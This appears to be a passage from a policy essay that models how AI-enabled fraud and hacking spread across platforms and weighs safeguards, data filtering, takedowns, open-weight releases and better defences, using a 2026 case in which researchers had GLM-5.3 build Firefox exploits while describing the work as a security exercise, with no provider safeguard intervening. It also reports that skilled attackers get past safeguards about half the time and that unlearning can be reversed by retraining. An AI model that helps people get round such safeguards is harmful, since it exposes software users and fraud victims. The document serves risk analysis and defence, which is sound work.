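The first step is a factual claim, and it could be false for another platform. Ostrel's R was originally 2, so the company had to prevent more than half of all recruitment, and safeguards in the model might not achieve that. In a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. If Ostrel's potential recruits were equally skilled and persistent, a safeguard would stop only about half of them,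 and R would be about 1.

Developers therefore combine several safeguards, a strategy called defence in depth. A second safeguard that stopped half the remaining recruits would lower R to 0.5. But people who get past one safeguard are probably better than average at getting past others. If four in five of them also got past the second, R would be 0.8.

The second step is a theorem that applies only while R stays below 1 and the chains stay on Ostrel. A chain that reaches a service where the fraud sustains itself may never end, and it can keep sending people back to Ostrel.

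The third step doesn't follow from the other two, because the fraud can continue even if every chain ends, as long as new chains keep starting. The managers would also have to show that no new seeds will arrive, which they can't do while people can learn the fraud on open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

Reducing R is still very useful. If Ostrel starts with no fraudsters and 20 seeds arrive each month, lowering R from 1.2 to 0.6 reduces the number of cases in the first year from about 3,550 to about 525.

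### Enough for which aim?

Whether that reduction is enough depends on what Ostrel wants to achieve.

| Aim | What it requires | Is an R of 0.6 enough, with 20 seeds a month? |
|---|---|---|
| No sustained spread | R below 1, including recruits who reach Ostrel through other services | Yes, unless the fraud sustains itself through other services |
| Few cases | A low value of s/(1 − R) | Only if 50 new cases a month is acceptable |
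| No cases | No seeds | No |
| No disaster | Very few cases, or a very small chance of disaster in each | Depends on how dangerous each case is |

Ostrel can't reach zero cases by stopping recruitment alone. Even at an R of 0, 20 seeds would still arrive in an average month, so the chance of a month without a new case would be about one in 500 million. The seeding rate would have to fall to about 0.7 a month for half of all months to have no new case.

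Whether the number of cases is low also depends on which cases are counted. If Ostrel reduces R from 0.6 to 0, its new cases fall from 50 a month to 20, or by 60 per cent. A government might also count the 100 people a month who, like Carl, commit the same fraud with downloaded models. Its total would fall from 150 to 120, or by 20 per cent, assuming that Ostrel's fraudsters had recruited none of those 100.

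### Fewer arrivals or less recruitment

Ostrel could spend its next budget on keeping seeds out or on stopping recruitment. Since the number of new cases is s/(1 − R), a 10 per cent cut in seeding always reduces cases by 10 per cent, while the effect of a 10 per cent cut in R depends on how high R already is.

| R before the cut | Fewer cases if seeding falls by 10% | Fewer cases if R falls by 10% |
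|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 47% |

At R = 0.6, for example, a 10 per cent cut brings R to 0.54. New cases fall from 20/0.4 = 50 a month to 20/0.46, or about 43.

When R is cut by a very small percentage, cases fall by about R/(1 − R) times that percentage. This ratio is also the average number of further cases that each seed causes. It equals 1 at R = 0.5, where small percentage cuts in R and in the seeding rate have the same effect. For larger cuts, the two have equal effects at a higher R. For example, halving R lowers cases more than halving the seeding rate only if R is above two thirds.

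Successful work on recruitment makes further work on recruitment less valuable. If Ostrel repeatedly cut R by 10 per cent, starting from 0.6, new cases would fall from 50 a month to 43, 39, 36 and 33. Repeatedly cutting seeding by 10 per cent instead would bring them to 45, 41, 36 and 33. After ten rounds, cases would be at about 25 a month with the cuts in R and about 17 with the cuts in seeding. Cuts in R alone can't bring cases below 20 a month, because there are 20 seeds a month.

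Ostrel can make both cuts. Cutting each by 10 per cent reduces new cases from 50 to 39 a month. The formula doesn't include the costs of the two cuts, which may differ greatly, or the people who move to a rival service.

### A rare disaster

For some kinds of misuse, even a few cases may be too many. Suppose the 20 people who bring a misuse to Ostrel each month are hackers instead of romance fraudsters, and each case has a 1-in-1,000 chance of shutting down a region's hospitals for weeks. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster among N cases is

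1 − 0.999^N.

| R | Cases a year | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 600 | 45% |
| 0.3 | 343 | 29% |
| 0 | 240 | 21% |

Even if Ostrel stopped all recruitment, the chance of at least one disaster would be about one in five each year and 91 per cent over ten years.

To bring the yearly risk below 5 per cent, Ostrel could have no more than about 51 cases a year. Even with no recruitment, it would have to reduce seeding from 20 cases a month to about four. Making each case less dangerous would work better. If hospitals improved their defences so that the chance of a case causing disaster fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the yearly risk would be about 6 per cent, even with R still at 0.6.

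Better defences also protect against hackers who never use Ostrel. Suppose another 100 people a month attempt the same attacks with downloaded models. With R at 0.6 on Ostrel, there would be 1,800 cases a year in all, and an 83 per cent chance of at least one disaster. Stopping all recruitment on Ostrel would lower this chance only to 76 per cent. If better defences instead halved the chance of disaster in each case, it would fall to 59 per cent.

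These probabilities are invented. But when any single case could cause a rare disaster, the total number of cases and the danger of each matter more than whether R is above 1.

### Software attacks in 2026

Software attacks are a good test of what restricting one platform can achieve, because Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only about 20 weeks after Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders.

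That limit, part of Project Glasswing, was a much stronger measure than reducing R. If its checks work, a company that chooses its customers this carefully can prevent nearly all misuse of the model on its service, both by seeds and by the people they would have recruited.

The restriction could not stop other companies from developing similar models. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* described the likely result as a temporary advantage for well-resourced defenders, noting that AI capabilities advance over months, while Anthropic expected that securing critical infrastructure might take years. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) reported that by June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance believed nobody could keep powerful offensive capabilities from malicious actors any longer.

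Fasano and colleagues report that participants in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use to break in) in critical software before GLM-5.3's release.

This head start is worth more the faster defenders fix the flaws they find. Suppose a set of programs contains 1,000 dangerous flaws. If defenders eliminate 2 per cent of the remaining flaws each week, about 670 will be left after 20 weeks. If they eliminate 10 per cent each week, about 120 will be left. This example ignores the flaws that new code adds.

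*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports Z.ai's own results on two tests. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent at finding and confirming flaws in source code, slightly ahead of Anthropic's later Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8 per cent. It scored 54.4 per cent at building working attacks, called exploits, against hardened software, compared with 78.0 per cent for Mythos 5. GLM-5.3's relative strength at finding flaws might help defenders a little, since they can often fix a flaw without first building an exploit for it.

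Other tests also suggest strong but incomplete abilities. The security research firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks, and the model completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

After Anthropic's tests in September, Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, though they acknowledged that defenders could use the model too. CAISI had already found that the safeguards of the previous version, GLM-5.2, allowed it to help develop exploits.

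### Attacks before the update arrives

After developers fix a flaw, users remain exposed until they receive the update. In an open-source program such as the Firefox browser, anyone can read the corrected code as soon as the developers publish it. An attacker can work backwards from the correction to the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. The time between publication and the update is called the patch gap.

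Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, they gave the model only information that was public when the version came out. It succeeded against all six by building a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor having to click anything. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

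Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker might not need all of that preparation. If one attacker did the preparation and shared the results, others could start for much less, so a single toolmaker could lead to many further cases.

The model's success also had limits. In one attempt, it found a way to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections kept it from the file. It had to combine several steps, and the attacks on the most recent versions relied on a second flaw that nobody had made public. Similar attempts against Chrome failed, although Ament and colleagues spent about another $100,000 on them. They expect more capable open models to do better, but do not say whether attackers or defenders will benefit more overall.

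### What nobody knows about the attackers

In October 2026, researchers and companies disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people called the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) mentions the PHP2Shell flaws and others in GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. Lambert cautions against reading much into that incident, because the industry has had large thefts for many years.

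The timing of the October disclosures, about two months after GLM-5.3's release, is not enough to blame the model for them, because a rise in disclosures could come from more attacks, better defence or both. A disclosure means that somebody reported a flaw, which is often the first step towards fixing it. Defenders were also using AI to look for flaws, and Project Glasswing alone had found thousands. Lambert saw the strain on people who respond to cyberattacks as a sign that the system was working.

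Nobody appears to have published a count of attackers who used GLM-5.3, or an estimate of how many learned to use it from others, so we can't calculate a seeding rate or an R for this misuse. Someone who runs the model privately leaves no record with any provider. It is also unclear how many of the attackers who used GLM-5.3 would have attacked anyway, with another model or with none.

Even records from companies that host the model for customers might not settle the question. Ament and colleagues described their work to GLM-5.3 as a security exercise, but otherwise acted as a real attacker would. No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, intervened.

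Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private AI agents could change criminal hacking deeply because they can help with many tasks at once. One criminal could manage a team of agents that break into networks and spread through them, and only occasionally check on their work. This is a forecast, and confirming it would take evidence from real attacks.

A few weeks without a disaster are also weak evidence. The probability of a month without one is 37 per cent if someone expected about one disaster a month after the release, and 96 per cent if they expected one every two years. A quiet month therefore counts somewhat against the first forecast and hardly at all against the second. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) had warned a year earlier, in *Beyond the Binary*, against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety, because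 models' capabilities were advancing so quickly.

### The case for making misuse harder

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues' argument that imperfect obstacles still reduce harm applies to fraud as well as deepfakes. Many people who would use a simple app to commit fraud or make deepfakes won't spend a weekend learning how to modify a model.

Casper and Kamachee apply a similar approach to terrorism in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, 2026). The paper examines how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major attack, and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack might happen.

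Obstacles reduce the number of cases more than they reduce the risk of disaster, because they mostly stop people with little skill. Suppose 45 of 50 monthly cases involve unskilled people, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, and the other five involve experts, each with a 1-in-100 chance. An obstacle that stops 80 per cent of the unskilled people and none of the experts reduces cases by 72 per cent, but reduces the expected number of disasters by only about 7 per cent.

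This example may understate the effect of strict closed services, which can slow down experts too when they need capabilities that open models don't yet have.

### Filtering the training data

Bengio and colleagues describe "unlearning" techniques, which aim to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but users can reverse them by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data seems more robust, because the model never learns it.

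Casper and colleagues review the evidence on filtering training data, which has substantially reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. In one project, filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another team found that its version of filtering did not work on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering seems more effective when it covers an entire field of science or engineering than when it targets a simple tendency, such as writing toxic text.

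Romance fraud is a poor candidate for filtering because a model that has never seen a romance scam can still write affectionate messages, and removing all affectionate writing from the training data would be impractical. Software attacks are also difficult to filter because programmers need the same knowledge to fix flaws that attackers use to exploit them. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question. Bengio and colleagues add that coding ability is very valuable commercially, which gives model developers a reason not to limit it.

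Filtering also affects only the developer's own models. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish the kind of model another considers too dangerous to release. If three companies had equally good open models and only two filtered their data, people who wanted the missing knowledge could use the third company's model. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose tiered release, in which more open access depends on evidence that a model is safe. They found no common standard for deciding how open access should be.

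### Takedowns and shared warnings

Hosting sites can remove modified models, but later removal prevents fewer cases. In the earlier example of an open-weight release, half of the 120 extra seeds arrived in the first month. A takedown that stopped all further arrivals at the end of that month would prevent 60 seeds and, at R = 0.6, 150 cases. A takedown at the end of the third month would prevent only 15 seeds and about 38 cases. Real takedowns would prevent fewer, because some copies would survive elsewhere.

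Providers can also warn one another about people they have banned. Suppose again that 12 of Ostrel's 20 monthly seeds come from rival services and eight come from open-weight models. If shared warnings let Ostrel refuse half of those 12, monthly seeds would fall from 20 to 14 and monthly new cases from 50 to 35. Ostrel would need to reduce R from 0.6 to about 0.43 to get the same result by acting only on its own service.

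OpenAI and Anthropic have exchanged such information in individual cases. If more companies did so routinely, a banned fraudster would have fewer closed services to choose from. But a mistaken warning could exclude an innocent customer from several services at once, and companies would have no earlier ban to report for the people who learned on open-weight models.

### The case for open models

Lambert argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. Lambert expected more security incidents, but thought existing risks would accelerate rather than jump suddenly. The release of GLM-5.3 seemed to confirm this, because more than a month later there was little public evidence of major change.

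On 30 October, after the wave of disclosures, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The software industry would have to change how it worked, at considerable expense. Lambert also thought that some AI safety researchers deserved more credit for predicting a period of instability. Still, a working exploit is only one stage of an attack, and someone with the Firefox exploit would also need to get victims to visit the malicious page.

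Lambert also thinks open models help balance attackers and defenders. Any small company can use GLM-5.3 to check its own software, whereas Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview. Defenders benefited from the Firefox experiment, for example, because Ament and colleagues reported the unpublished flaw that GLM-5.3 had used, and Mozilla fixed it in the Firefox version released on 27 October.

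This benefit has to offset the additional attacks. If a release doubles the number of attackers, harm stays the same only if defenders halve each attacker's chance of success. Nobody has measured either effect for GLM-5.3. The balance probably varies between organisations, since a large technology company can act on a newly found flaw faster than a small hospital.

The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, notes that Anthropic has a financial motive to warn people against open models, but believes its warning about GLM-5.3 anyway. Ament and colleagues' experiment, which did not depend on Anthropic's tests, supports at least the claim that GLM-5.3 can build serious exploits, though it doesn't show how often criminals use the model to build them.

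### The case for better defences

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) considers it impractical to prevent skilled users from misusing AI. Safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, but attackers keep finding ways around them, and skilled users can run open models without safeguards. Rescorla therefore recommends that policymakers focus on limiting the damage from misuse. Lambert and Rescorla agree that society will have to adapt to capable open models, but Rescorla is less optimistic about the near future and thinks cybersecurity currently favours attackers.

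For software, limiting the damage mostly means fixing flaws and delivering the fixes quickly. jyn expects AI to make finding and fixing flaws much faster and considers deployment the hard part. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* examined 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs programs on web pages and found a median of 19 days from fix to release. Companies often take many weeks or months to fix flaws in their own systems. Z.ai's two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3's weights was shorter than both of these periods.

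If an attacker needs two days to turn a published fix into an exploit, shortening the gap from 19 days to seven reduces users' exposure from 17 days to five, or by about 70 per cent. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, but Ament and colleagues warn that even this might not be fast enough. They recommend that developers keep fixes private until release, move them more quickly from test versions to the main one, and avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws.

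Fraud can't be patched like software, but other defences could have a similar effect. Suppose banks start delaying large transfers to new recipients, and this halves the average loss per romance fraud. Victims would benefit whether the fraudster used Ostrel, a rival or a downloaded model. Fraud would also pay less, so fewer people might take it up or teach it. If seeding and R each fell by 10 per cent as a result, Ostrel would have 39 new cases a month instead of 50, and total losses from fraud on its service would fall by about 61 per cent.

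Rescorla suggests that better ways to prove where genuine content came from could reduce the risk from AI-generated disinformation, because people could check a real video even if they couldn't reliably detect a fake one. That would do little for someone whose classmates are sharing a sexual deepfake, which can be humiliating even when everyone knows it is fake. The obstacles that Kamachee, Casper and colleagues recommend matter more for this kind of misuse, because much of the harm occurs as soon as somebody makes and shares the image.
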